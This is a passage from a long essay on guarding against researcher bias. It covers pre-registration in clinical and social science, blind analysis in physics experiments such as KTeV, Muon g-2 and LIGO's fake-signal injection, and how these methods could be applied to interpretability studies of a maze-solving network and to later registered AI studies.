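A plan that names an outcome but leaves the analysis open does little to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the data. Bastian describes a study of randomised trials in economics by Abel Brodeur and colleagues, which found that registered trials showed no fewer signs of data-dependent analysis than unregistered ones. Only registered trials with a full analysis plan seemed to do better. Even careful researchers can't register a choice they don't notice they are making. Maziarz cites observations of a Dutch medical team that made some decisions without noticing that there were alternatives.

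Researchers also depart from detailed plans. Aline Claesen and colleagues checked the first 27 studies to earn a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. According to Bastian, only three had either followed their plan completely or disclosed every departure. Fourteen included unplanned analyses, and only three of those disclosed them. Some of the other departures were trivial. Rubin collects similar counts from five fields and estimates that about three-quarters of pre-registered studies deviate in some way.

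Rubin argues that allowing deviations from a registered plan defeats the purpose of registering it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. Suppose a plan specifies Student's t-test, which assumes that two groups are equally variable. The data violate this assumption, so the researchers sensibly switch to Welch's t-test, which doesn't require it. Other samples would have prompted other switches. The procedure therefore contains an unknown number of possible tests, so nobody can calculate its false-positive rate or judge how severe it is.

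The psychologist Daniël Lakens replies that readers can judge a deviation from the plan by asking which other analyses were defensible and what results they give. This is the better guide in practice, because an unknown error rate may still be low. With two tests at 5 per cent each, the chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed 10 per cent, and it is much closer to 5 per cent when the tests usually agree, as these two do. Without a plan, readers would not know that the researchers had switched tests.

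What the researchers knew when they made the change also matters. The trialists behind PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for resistant high blood pressure, told Goldacre and colleagues that they had fixed their outcomes and analysis before unblinding the data. Under CONSORT, they still had to report any change made after the trial began. But such a change is much less worrying than one made after unblinding, because trialists who do not know which patients received which drug can hardly pick an outcome because it favours a particular drug.

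### Safe predictions and favourable designs

Rubin's other argument uses Karl Popper's measure of severity, which is the probability of a result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability on background knowledge alone. If these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, the ratio is 1.06, and a successful prediction gives little support to the hypothesis because the result was likely anyway. If the second probability is 0.20, the ratio is 4.75. Neither probability depends on when the researcher made the prediction, so Rubin concludes that registration does not help in assessing this kind of severity.

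That is a useful warning against giving credit for registered predictions that could hardly fail, whether about a drug or the inside of a neural network. But the ratio does not count failures that the researcher hides. Someone who tests 14 risky predictions and reports only the successful one gets a high score. Rubin, following Popper, relies on criticism from other scientists to correct such biases, but they cannot take the 13 failures into account if nobody reports them.

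Maziarz's main objection is that researchers can register a perfect plan and follow it exactly, yet still have chosen the design because it was likely to give a favourable or novel result. He calls this pre-hacking. A company might enrol only the patients most likely to respond. It might also compare a drug that causes a dry mouth with a sugar pill, rather than with a placebo that has the same side effect, so that patients can guess what they are taking. Since journals reward novelty, competing teams may each register a slightly different design, and the field will accumulate sound but contradictory studies.

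Registration cannot prevent this, but it puts the design on record, so a critic can object to the sugar pill before the results arrive. Maziarz suggests running every defensible analysis and reporting the whole range of results, which would stop researchers from picking a favourable analysis but not from picking favourable patients.

### Time and delay

Goldacre and colleagues spent between one and seven hours checking each trial, or between 67 and 469 hours for the whole sample. It is unrealistic to expect interested readers to do this work, which is a good reason to write plans that a checker can quickly compare with the paper.

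The main drawback of registered reports is the wait for reviewers before the research can begin. Peer Community in Registered Reports, a free review service that researchers run independently of journals, lets authors book reviewers while they are still writing the plan, with the aim of cutting the wait from months to days. In 2024, three years after the service launched, Bastian could find no figures on its actual turnaround. Pre-registration remains uncommon in some fields. In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* found it in only 201 of 2,006 articles.

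## Blind analysis in particle physics and gravitational-wave astronomy

Researchers who pre-register a study fix their analysis before they have results. Physicists often cannot do this fully, because they learn how a large detector behaves partly by studying its data. Blind analysis lets them keep adjusting their methods on real data while hiding the answer, or the part of the data that would reveal it, until they have finished those adjustments.

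Frank Dunnington used blind analysis in 1932, when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on an angle in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to make the angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and measured it only after he had finished the rest of the analysis. The practice became common from about 1990, according to Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*.

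### Drifting values and tuned selections

Dunnington warned that it is easy to "unconsciously work toward a certain value". The best-known suspected case involves four measurements of the speed of light made between 1930 and 1940, which roughly agreed with one another but were about 17 kilometres per second too low. A later study of their errors suggested that an investigator looks for mistakes until the result is close to the accepted value, and then stops.

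Klein and Roodman also examined past measurements of four quantities, including the neutron's lifetime. They compared each new measurement with the average published before it and with the 2004 average, using chi-squared, which sums the squared differences in units of the stated uncertainties. Chance alone should give a total of about 83. The total was 131.2 for the earlier averages and 249.7 for the 2004 averages, so new measurements tended to be closer to the values physicists already accepted than to those accepted in 2004.

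This is weak evidence of bias. Klein and Roodman chose the four quantities themselves, and they point out that successive experiments may have shared a faulty technique, which would produce the same pattern. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (Golub, 2023) adds that the values jumped when accuracy improved greatly, which suggests a change of technique. Results can also agree too well. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* (Roodman, 2003) describes 14 measurements comparing the lifetimes of two kinds of B meson, a short-lived particle. Chance would produce agreement as close as theirs only 1.5 per cent of the time.

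Showing how bias could arise is easier than proving that it did. Physicists select events with a series of cuts, which are rules such as "keep only events above this energy". Many settings for a cut may be equally good, but each lets through slightly different events. A physicist who watches the result while choosing can end up with settings that happen to favour the hoped-for signal.

Klein and Roodman give an example with 2,500 background events and no signal. Ten cuts should each keep 90 per cent of the events, leaving 2,500 × 0.9^10, or about 872. If tuning makes each cut keep 1 per cent more events than it should in the region of interest, the total rises by a factor of 1.01^10, or 10.5 per cent, which adds about 91 events. Chance fluctuations in a count of 872 are about √872, or 30, so the physicist sees a false signal of roughly three standard deviations. Klein and Roodman concede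 that a bias of 1 per cent in every cut would take some effort, or an initial lucky fluctuation.

### The hidden signal box

Experiment E791 at Brookhaven National Laboratory looked for a neutral kaon, another short-lived particle, decaying into a muon and an electron. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, did not predict this decay, and the experiment could have detected it if it happened about once in 10^11 decays. Because the decay would be so rare, one or two events would decide the result. Almost any event looks odd in some way if a physicist examines it closely enough, so a team that could see those events could easily have found a reason to keep or reject them.

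The team plotted each event by two quantities: the mass of the particle that would have produced the muon and electron, and their combined sideways momentum relative to the beam. A real decay would have the kaon's mass and almost no sideways momentum. They hid the events in a box around that point and set their cuts using events with more sideways momentum. When they opened the box, it was empty, so they reported an upper limit on how often the decay happens.

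A hidden box works only if physicists know where the signal would appear and can estimate from outside the box how much background to expect inside it. The box should also be larger than the final signal region, so that they can adjust the region's edges without seeing its contents. In a search for a new particle of unknown mass, they may not know where to put the box. Researchers looking for the Higgs boson used earlier data to place it. According to Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts*, they saw hints of a particle at about 125 gigaelectronvolts in data taken up to the end of 2011, and then hid that range in the new data until they had tested their model on the rest.

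### The hidden offset

A hidden signal box does not work for measuring a quantity that depends on millions of events. The KTeV experiment at Fermilab measured ε′/ε, a small difference between matter and antimatter in kaon decays. Two earlier experiments disagreed about its value by roughly 2.5 standard deviations, and theorists' estimates ranged from a few × 10^−4 to perhaps 15 × 10^−4. KTeV also had to correct its event counts by about 10 per cent for decays that the detector missed, and this correction was much larger than the effect it was looking for. Small choices in the correction could easily have moved the result towards either side of the disagreement.

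KTeV's fitting program therefore displayed

hidden value = (+1 or −1) × (ε′/ε) + C

and drew both the sign and the constant C at random without showing them. C came from a bell curve centred on zero with a width of about 60 units, wide enough to cover every earlier result and prediction.

Suppose the true fitted value is 28, the hidden sign is −1 and C is −41. The screen shows −28 − 41 = −69. The physicists then improve a correction, which raises the fitted value to 30, and the screen shows −71. They can see that the correction changes the result by 2 units and that the uncertainty of the fit is the same as before, but they can't tell whether the result has moved towards the theorists' range or away from it. At the end they subtract C from −71, which gives −30, and reverse the sign to get 30.

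KTeV removed the hidden sign early, because the team needed to know the direction of changes to assess its errors fully, but kept C hidden until a week before the announcement. *Observation of Direct CP Violation* (1999) reported a first result of 28.0, with a statistical uncertainty of 3.0 and a systematic uncertainty of 2.8. This was well above the theorists' range, and a team that had seen it during the analysis might have kept looking for mistakes, perhaps with some justification. Blinding had kept expectations out of the first result but could not ensure its accuracy, and *The Final Measurement of Epsilon'/Epsilon from KTeV* (2009), which used the full data, gave 19.2 ± 2.1.

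### The detuned clock of Muon g-2

The Muon g-2 experiment, also at Fermilab, put an offset into the equipment itself. A muon is a heavier relative of the electron, and its spin wobbles in a magnetic field at a rate that depends slightly on every kind of particle in nature. A disagreement with the predicted rate could reveal unknown particles. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven had found such a disagreement, so the Fermilab physicists knew which value would be exciting.

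Fermilab's Muon g-2 experiment timed the wobble of muons with a clock whose nominal rate was 40 million ticks a second. In March 2018, two Fermilab scientists outside the collaboration set the clock to a different rate that only they knew, according to Fermilab's *Why is the Muon g-2 Experiment Shifting Time?*. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives the rate for the last three years of data as between 39.997 and 39.999 million ticks a second.

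If the clock ticked 39.998 million times a second, an analyst who assumed 40 million would measure a true second as 0.99995 seconds. The signal oscillates about 229,077.5 times a second, so the analyst would calculate a frequency of 229,077.5 ÷ 0.99995, or about 229,089.0 oscillations a second. The possible clock settings cover a range of 50 parts per million, more than 90 times the uncertainty of the Brookhaven measurement. Analysts could not have found the true frequency from the data without knowing the true clock rate.

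Five teams analysed the data, and each added its own secret offset in software so that no team would drift towards another's answer. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) describes the procedure. A team chose a phrase, and a program converted it into a random shift of up to about 24 parts per million without displaying the shift. The same phrase always gave the same shift, so the team could repeat its fits and compare them. Unlike the clock, this second layer depended on trust, since anyone with the phrase and the program could presumably have worked out the shift.

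Near the end, the teams switched to a common offset, still unknown to them, and compared results. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reports that the comparison exposed minor problems in two of the seven averaged analyses. Fixing them changed the values by a few parts per billion. The teams learned the clock rate only after they had frozen everything else. The final value of the muon's anomaly, (g−2)/2, was 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion.

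The prediction changed more than the measurement did. In 2021 the measured value was 4.2 standard deviations from the predicted value. By 2025 theorists had replaced one part of the calculation, and their new prediction agreed with the experiment. If the older prediction had influenced the experimenters, their result would have shifted away from the value that theory now supports.

### The injected signal

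In some searches, researchers cannot use a box or an offset because they have to see all the data to recognise detector faults. They can add fake signals instead. Researchers use the twin LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy to look for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that reach the Earth from events such as black hole mergers. Nobody had detected one directly by 2010. The analysts had agreed to let a few colleagues secretly decide whether to add fake signals to the data.

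The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *Blind Injection* sets out the rules for an earlier round, in 2007. The organisers drew the number of fake signals at random with an average of one, which gave a 37 per cent chance of none, 37 per cent of one and 18 per cent of two. Analysts therefore could not assume that a signal they found was fake, or that they had missed one if they found nothing. The detectors recorded the injections in a data channel that the analysts promised not to open.

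On 16 September 2010 the detectors recorded a strong signal that seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the researchers called it the Big Dog. To estimate how often noise in two detectors would coincide to imitate such a signal, they shifted one detector's data in time against the other's, so that no real wave could line up, and counted the coincidences that remained. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports that the shifts produced the equivalent of 200,000 years of data, with five coincidences at least as strong as the Big Dog, or one in 40,000 years. Because the search covered six categories of event, the researchers divided this interval by six and got about one in 7,000 years. All five coincidences paired the Big Dog in one detector with noise in the other, and no coincidences that strong remained when the Big Dog was excluded.

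According to LIGO, the collaborations wrote a paper announcing the discovery, a separate committee checked the work, and the members voted unanimously that it was ready. On 14 March 2011, they opened an envelope in front of 300 people, with another 100 on a video link, and learned that the signal was fake.

The analysts had found the signal, but they had placed it in the wrong part of the sky and identified two black holes where the organisers had meant to simulate a black hole and a neutron star. These mistakes arose because the injection team had used old software with an outdated model of the wave and a sign error for one detector. After allowing for these errors, the analysts recovered the right answer. The exercise had therefore tested the injection team as well as the analysts.

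### Opening the box, and errors found afterwards

Klein and Roodman recommend that the wider collaboration, not the analysts, decide when to unblind. Muon g-2 required a unanimous decision, according to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022). Before unblinding, the analysis should also have passed every check that does not reveal the answer. *CP Violation in K0 Decays* describes how KTeV tested its model of the detector on other, more common kaon decays before using it on the decays it was measuring. Even after these checks, unblinding is uncomfortable. James Mott, who read out one of Muon g-2's secret numbers in July 2023, told the American Physical Society that there was "only one way it goes right" and many ways it could go wrong.

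When the team opens the box, it may find events that are obviously background and that a cut would have removed if anyone had thought of it. Klein and Roodman allow two responses. The team can keep the events and accept a weaker result, or it can add the missing cut, disclose that it did so after unblinding, and estimate how the late change affects the statistics. Ideally, it chooses between these before opening the box. It may not adjust the cuts to remove individual events.

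While working on the last three years of data, the Muon g-2 team found errors in its two published results. It had underestimated two small effects and made a sign error in a correction. Together, the fixes shifted the earlier results by 50 and 98 parts per billion, and the second shift was about half that result's stated uncertainty. The team knew how the corrections changed the old results, but it settled them before unblinding the new data, so it could not choose them to make the old and new results agree.

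### Delay, fake data and hidden backgrounds

Klein and Roodman, who favour blinding, say that it slows an analysis only because people check their work more carefully before they look at the result. Symmetry reports that some scientists find blind analyses slower and harder to design, and feel that studying fake data wastes their time. The Big Dog, a fake signal, took up almost six months, and astronomers used several telescopes to search for an afterglow.

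Fake signals also have to be convincing, which takes simulation work. *Blinding Strategies for Dark Matter Searches* (Loer, 2019) describes how the CDMSlite experiment replaced some of its real events with fakes. Its calibration events differed subtly from the real data, so the team had to build artificial pulses from templates and add recorded noise. In the ADMX experiment, which scans for dark matter one frequency at a time, the operators must rescan any frequency where they injected a signal, so each fake takes up running time.

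A closed box can also hide detector problems. In CDMSlite's second run, a source of clustered background events suddenly appeared in the region where a dark matter signal would appear. Loer notes that a team with a closed box would not have seen it. The related SuperCDMS experiment at the Soudan mine found too many events in a detector with a short-circuited electrode. The events looked sound, and the likely cause was a mistake in how the background model treated that electrode. The LUX dark matter experiment used fake events instead of a closed box because its physicists needed to examine every stray particle.

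As a compromise, some experiments open only part of their data. The LIGO and Virgo teams tuned their search on about 10 per cent of their data and excluded that part when they calculated upper limits. SuperCDMS planned to open 25 per cent of the data from its next detectors and then discard that part. Opening part of the data reveals common faults, but a fault that appears halfway through the run may still fall in the closed part.

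### Golub's objection

Golub, a physicist at North Carolina State University, thinks blinding has very little benefit to offset these drawbacks. He argues that medicine needed blinding because patients respond to hints and drug companies want particular results, whereas physicists have shown little evidence of such bias. His most serious charge is that blinding has led physicists to publish a result they knew was wrong.

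In 1985 a group at the University of California at Irvine tested Newton's law of gravity by measuring the pull of metal masses on a delicate balance, looking for deviations as small as one part in 10,000. Someone outside the group kept the exact value of one 43-gram mass secret. The group knew it only to within 1 per cent, which was 100 times too imprecise to reveal the answer, and put in the true value when the analysis was finished. They later improved the analysis and published both the new result and the original one.

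Klein and Roodman write that there is "no reason to publish a result known to be wrong" merely because the analysis was blind. Golub, who takes the Irvine group's case from them, thinks this rule contradicts their approval of the group. But Klein and Roodman describe improvements to the analysis, not an error that made the first result false. The group also published both results, so readers could see how much the answer changed after unblinding. A group that published only the blind result while knowing of a serious mistake would deserve Golub's criticism, but he gives no example of one.

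Golub's criticism is stronger for KTeV, where hiding the sign made errors harder to assess. Klein and Roodman report this too. The team solved the problem by no longer hiding the sign, while keeping the hidden offset. Golub also cites a physicist who missed a decay that "could have been seen on the first day" because the team was concentrating on reducing background. But the team looked in the wrong place because an earlier experiment had wrongly suggested that the decay was at least 100 times rarer than it was. This supports looking at some of the data early but is hardly an argument against blinding.

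Golub's contrast between medicine and physics also matters for audits of AI models. A company that audits a model it hopes to release has a stake in the result, much as a drug company does when it tests its own drug.

### A closed box of mazes

In *Blinding multiprobe cosmological experiments*, Muir, Bernstein and colleagues (2020) write that a blinding method must be able to move a result into or out of the range researchers expect, must leave their error checks working, and must be practical. All three techniques have a version for the maze network, and these requirements help to show where each version fails.

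For a hidden box, the key holder generates a large set of mazes and withholds from the analyst those with a decision square, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The analyst develops a method on the other mazes and a tenth of the withheld ones, and nobody uses that tenth again. The analyst then freezes the program that selects channels, the edit and its strength, the measure of success, and the result that would count against the claim. Klein and Roodman warn that blind techniques do not work where people pick out signals by inspecting events one at a time, so a program has to select the channels. The maze team chose their channels by eye and would have had to turn that judgement into a rule.

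The analyst needs the open tenth because the other mazes are a poor guide to the closed ones. Where both goals lie along the same route, a channel that matters only when they conflict may never become active. Physicists face the same problem when they estimate the background inside a box from events outside it. Here, the mazes inside and outside the box differ in whether the goals conflict, which determines whether such a channel matters.

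The box also fails if the analyst can make new mazes. Anyone with the network can draw a maze with a decision square and run it in seconds, whereas a physicist cannot produce another million kaon decays at a desk. The key holder would therefore have to run the network for the analyst, or at least log every maze the analyst tries. Because the key holder draws the box around two suspected goals, a third could go unnoticed, like the unexpected background in CDMSlite. To help catch such a goal, the key holder should open all the mazes for exploration after the main test.

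One great advantage of mazes over kaons is that the key holder can generate a new hidden set if the analyst finds a programming error after unblinding. The analyst can then report the corrected result on the new mazes alongside the original result.

### Offsets and swapped labels

When the maze team swapped activations, the most probable action changed 40 per cent of the time if the cheese positions differed and 11 per cent of the time if they matched. A program could disguise this difference of 29 percentage points by adding a secret constant. If the constant were −47, the analyst would see −18.

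The analyst could easily undo this offset. If the program adds the constant to every comparison, the analyst can submit an edit that changes nothing and read off the constant, because the edit's true effect is zero. An analyst with a copy of the network could also bypass the program and calculate the difference directly. Muir and colleagues consider a shift applied only to the final numbers very weak protection, and recommend altering the data at an earlier stage. For the maze network, that means the key holder runs the edits and returns only disguised results. The program should leave control comparisons undisguised, so that the analyst can still check for errors, and should reject edits that change nothing in the disguised comparison.

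A secret offset hides where a particular value lies from a physicist who may be drawn towards it. Even a secure offset would not stop the most likely bias in interpretability research, where the researcher usually wants a bigger effect. If a stronger edit moves the displayed result from −18 to −10, the analyst knows that the effect has grown by 8 points and can keep tuning. Blinding must also hide the direction of change, which was the purpose of KTeV's secret sign.

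Swapping labels is a simpler way to hide the result. The BABAR experiment in California compared the decay times of particles and antiparticles. Roodman describes how its physicists reversed one of the two distributions and shifted the zero point, so that they could examine the plots without seeing the asymmetry. They also avoided drawing the fitted curve over the data, because its smooth shape would have revealed the asymmetry. In the maze, the program could use a hidden coin toss to decide which of the cheese and the corner is labelled "P" and which "Q", then report how an edit changes the mouse's tendency to step towards each.

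An analyst can tune an edit until P falls sharply, but won't know whether P was the cheese until the key is revealed. If the effect is only noise, it will go in the predicted direction half the time, so one success means little. If the key holder tosses a new coin for each of five independent comparisons, noise will give the predicted direction in all five only once in 32 attempts. Blinding no longer protects the result if the analyst can work out what a label means from an easy case, such as a maze in which the mouse stands next to the cheese, or if one direction is obvious in advance. For example, an analyst who saw 40 per cent under label A and 11 per cent under label B would have little doubt about which swap had moved the cheese.

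### A signal inserted into a copy

The key holder can also insert a known artificial signal into a copy of the network, which is a smaller change than training a planted model for the audit queue. For example, the key holder might alter a few parameters so that three channels weakly track the bottom-left corner and push the mouse slightly towards it. The analyst receives the copy without knowing whether it contains an inserted signal. As in LIGO's 2007 rules, the number of insertions should be random and sometimes zero.

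The key holder can vary the strength of the signal over many copies to find the weakest one that the method reliably detects. This limit helps readers interpret a negative result. "We found no third goal" is weak evidence on its own, but it is stronger if the same method found nine out of ten artificial signals that each changed the mouse's path in 5 per cent of mazes.

An analyst who has the original network can defeat this test by subtracting its parameters from the copy's, which leaves only the inserted signal. Mini and colleagues studied a network that others can obtain, so the key holder would need to start from a new one and keep the original private. The key holder must also check that the insertion works as intended, since the Big Dog's organisers made a mistake in theirs. The key holder must then repeat the real analysis on the unaltered network, just as the LIGO and Virgo teams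 removed the fake signal before searching their data again.

Choosing the signal is harder. LIGO's organisers could calculate a merger's expected signal from general relativity, but no comparable theory describes what a learned goal looks like inside a network. The key holder therefore has to guess, and will probably insert something compact and tidy. The maze network's own cheese-seeking seems to be neither, since editing all eleven known channels still steered the mouse less well than moving the cheese did. An analyst could find every inserted signal and still miss a goal that training had spread across hundreds of channels.

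## Predictions written down before a maze-solving network was examined

Writing down predictions is a simpler precaution than blind analysis. It makes it harder for people to believe afterwards that they knew the result all along, though it hides nothing from them. The members of the maze team each recorded predictions during their project. In early 2023, after the team had finished its first experiments but before it published them, their supervisor, Alexander Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, asked readers of his post *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to put probabilities on a long list of questions. He promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive.

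Some of the questions had numerical thresholds:

- *Steering.* In at least 75 per cent of random mazes, could the team "easily edit the network to navigate to a range of maze destinations" by changing at most 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent of its activations?
- *Suppression.* Could an edit reduce how often the mouse got the cheese by 50, 70, 90 or 99 per cent, without reducing how often it reached the top-right corner by more than a quarter?
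- *Goals.* Did the network have a single goal that it planned towards, "several contextually activated goals", or "something else weirder"? The three probabilities had to add up to 1.

### Scoring the predictions

The suppression question has only a rough answer. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector in 100 mazes, the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, a reduction of 96 per cent. This seems to pass the 90 per cent threshold and miss the 99 per cent one, but it measures a single step, and the question was about getting the cheese. The question also excluded "trivial" edits, such as copying in activations from the same maze with its cheese in the top-right corner. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so a strict grader might exclude the subtraction too.

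The edit to a single activation in channel 55 falls within even the lowest threshold for steering, 0.01 per cent, which is about three of the layer's 32,768 activations. But the team did not report the share of mazes in which it worked. One reader had been 75 per cent confident that the team could not steer the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes even a third of the time. When someone asked for the figures, Turner guessed about 50 per cent for the top left and 14 per cent for the bottom right, and said he had not run the statistics. If those guesses are accurate, the reader was right only about the bottom right.

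Three readers assigned probabilities of 60, 20 and 15 per cent to "several contextually activated goals", which is what the team concluded. Turner explained that the team could not answer every question, because he had included some to avoid revealing its findings. He had also promised to post the team's answers in a retrospective, which does not seem to have appeared, though the results include a few of them. According to the results, Turner tried the channel 55 edit, one of the project's best-known results, without first recording a prediction.

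### Four distances

Before the project began, Turner proposed testing whether the mouse is more likely to go for cheese that is closer in a straight line, even when the path is equally long. A mouse that wanted its reward soon would care only about the number of steps. Under Turner's "shard theory", training instead produces several separate influences on behaviour, each triggered by situations like those that led to reward. Cheese that looks close might then attract the mouse even if the path to it is long.

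In its first regression, the team found four distances that helped predict whether the mouse would get the cheese. A negative coefficient means the mouse was less likely to get the cheese when that distance was greater.

| Distance | What the team says it expected | First coefficient | Later analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | Negative | −0.623 | Kept, on weak evidence |
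| Decision square to cheese, along the path | Negative | −1.084 | Kept |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | No separate advance prediction reported | −2.786 | Kept |
| Decision square to top-right 5×5 region, straight line | Negative | +1.326 | Dropped |

The fourth coefficient surprised the team. They had reasoned that a decision made far from the top-right region is less like the decisions in training, so the cheese should attract the mouse less. A reader gave an equally natural argument for the opposite sign, that a long walk to the corner makes the corner less attractive, so the mouse goes to the cheese instead. Either argument would have seemed obvious once the result was known, which is a good reason to choose between them beforehand.

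Another reader warned that even the sign of a coefficient can be misleading when predictors are correlated. The team published a fuller analysis about six weeks after the first results. The fourth distance, used alone, predicted the outcome correctly 70.8 per cent of the time, slightly worse than always guessing "cheese", and the team dropped it as a statistical artefact.

Of the three distances that remained, straight-line distance to the cheese, which Turner had singled out in advance, has the weakest support. His prediction may well be right, but making it in advance does not make up for the limited data. Straight-line distance is strongly correlated with path distance (0.886), and leaving it out lowers the regression's accuracy only from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent. The team told readers in the comments that it did not help in some regressions on a second batch of 10,000 runs. Mini and colleagues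 later reported only that their conclusions held on that batch. They also repeated the regression on 13 of the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained, including the one in the main study. The coefficient for straight-line distance was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one, while the coefficients for the other two distances were negative in all 13.

Overlapping predictors also spoiled some of the questions put to readers. TurnTrout had asked whether each of ten distances would matter when "controlling for the other factors on the list". One reader was 92 per cent confident that the mouse would favour cheese fewer steps from the top-right square. That distance had the expected sign when used alone, but the sign reversed in a regression on six distances, so the reader was probably wrong by the wording of the question. The team regards the reversal as another artefact,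 and nobody can score the prediction fairly.

### The runs the team called exceptions

Mini and colleagues describe being misled by their expectation that they would find a cheese goal and a top-right goal, which led them to treat behaviour that didn't fit as an exception (they "wrote off deviations" as "exceptions"). In maze 0, which they often used as an example, the mouse settles far below the top-right region, and it behaved similarly in several other mazes. They realised only shortly before publishing that the network's goals were richer than those two.

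Their recorded predictions did not prevent this because the questions used the same two categories. One question was whether the network combined a part that pursues the cheese with a part that pursues the corner. A person who answered "yes, 90 per cent" would have scored well however often the mouse went somewhere else. The option "something else weirder" left room for other goals, but nobody had specified what observations would support it. The regression also could not distinguish the corner from other destinations, because it recorded only whether the mouse got the cheese. A run that ended halfway up the right-hand side counted the same as one that ended in the corner.

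A sharper prediction might have helped, such as that the mouse would finish at the cheese or in the top-right region in at least 95 per cent of mazes. Every run that ended elsewhere would then have counted against it. One reader similarly asked whether the team had recorded what it expected if an assumption held and if it failed. Otherwise, the reader pointed out, people can explain away a wrong prediction and keep the assumptions they are most attached to. But the team would have had to doubt that there were only two destinations before writing such a prediction.

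Blinding would not have depended on that doubt. The team could have given randomly chosen recordings to a colleague who did not know where the cheese had been in training, and asked where the mouse tended to go. The colleague would probably have named the cheese, which is visible in every maze, but would have had no reason to treat the corner as a proper destination and the middle of the right-hand side as a mistake. Even a colleague who knew the theory could have sorted the final positions into "cheese", "top-right region" and "elsewhere". The team would then have had a count of the exceptions, which is harder to dismiss than a few odd runs.

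### Compared with a trial registry

The list of questions identified the network, defined the decision square, set numerical thresholds, and specified which mazes the questions about distances would exclude. A trial registry would also require these details. The list did not specify how many mazes the team would test or how they would measure success.

Several questions also depended on the team's judgement. One began "We will conclude that the policy contains at least two sub-policies". A reader replied "conclude what you want%", and another asked what "we will conclude" and "more promising" meant. To answer such questions, readers had to forecast the researchers' opinions, and researchers who expect two goals are more likely to conclude that there are two. A registry would want the team to state what observation would settle each question, such as how often the mouse must turn towards each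 target.

The timing also differed, because the maze team published its questions after its first experiments and already knew many of the answers that readers had to predict. Turner's promise to publish whatever came out was therefore a weaker commitment than a journal makes when it accepts a registered report.

The team's advance predictions were private, so outsiders have to trust its account of what they were and when it made them. Turner's prediction about language models is a partial exception. He says that in January 2023, after seeing the cheese vector work in a few mazes, he saw a 60 per cent chance that the same technique would quickly change what a language model values. The published results give this figure and two dated revisions, to 35 per cent on 4 March and 65 per cent on 9 March. Anyone can confirm that he held the 65 per cent estimate before his group published its results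 on steering a language model that May, but only the team can confirm the January estimate.

### Proposals for registering AI research

Researchers who build predictive models already hold back test data, but they can still choose the question that gives the best score. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, give an example from social media. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be almost 100 per cent accurate. When the same kind of model predicts the number of reposts, it explains only about 35 per cent of the variation. A researcher who tries both may publish only the first and call it a success.

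"Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling" proposes a template for registering a study in two stages. Before training a model, researchers record the question, the outcome, the data, the measure of success and the simpler methods they will compare it with. They can then develop the model freely, but they record the final method and its settings before opening the test data. Machine-learning researchers tried the template in an interview study, and several might have produced biased estimates without it.

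This would have suited the maze team, who needed to explore before they knew which distances mattered. After the first batch of mazes, they could have registered a prediction that straight-line distance to the cheese would improve accuracy by at least half a percentage point in the second. It did not help there, and the paper would then have recorded a failed prediction. Instead, the result was discussed as a puzzle in a comment thread.

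*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) extends the idea to studies that use language models as experimental subjects. Researchers would register the exact model version, the full text of every prompt and the rules for handling refusals. To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether models' estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, as people's do. Combining nine models with different prompts, questions and rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed a stronger effect than is usual in people, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could therefore pick a version to support almost any conclusion, though the study does not show that anyone has done so.

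The economist John Horton and colleagues object that registration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because researchers can run hundreds and report one. The same argument applies to the maze network. But low cost also makes it easy to explore first and register only the version that worked, so Vaccaro's template includes a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand. Researchers can lie about this, but an honest answer helps readers judge the result. Mini and colleagues, for example, reported that the cheese vector was the first edit they tried, which makes the result much more impressive than if it had been the best of twenty attempts.

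### Interpretability studies with registered predictions

By 2026 some interpretability researchers were registering predictions and publishing the failures. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which tests a way of steering language models towards a task, gives a predicted range for the average score on each of 12 tasks. It classes six predictions as falsified and six as partially confirmed, which is generous because all 12 scores were above the predicted range. On two tasks where the method was expected to fail almost completely or score poorly, it scored 0.473 and 0.632. Readers can see this because the paper prints the ranges next to the results.

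Other studies also produced unexpected results. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) reports the reverse of the geometric pattern its author had predicted for sparse autoencoder features. In *HiPACE* (2026), a correlation predicted to be negative came out at +0.41. The researchers accept that the registered test failed, but say the question remains open under a corrected measure. They may be right, and the registration lets readers see that the original prediction used a different measure.

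*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model retains during training, goes further and names seven results that would refute its claims, two of which occurred. If a check on the measurement itself fails, the researchers call the prediction unscoreable instead of counting it as a success or a failure. They also trained models from three more random starting points and left them unexamined so that they could test later predictions on them, much as physicists keep the box closed in a blind analysis.

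Two studies from October 2026 deal with changes to their plans. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) separately labels analyses that the researchers came up with late but for which they wrote down how to interpret the result before running them. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), researchers discarded their first set of text samples because of a flaw in how they had drawn them. They list this as a deviation and say they decided it before scoring anything, so the scores could not have influenced the decision.

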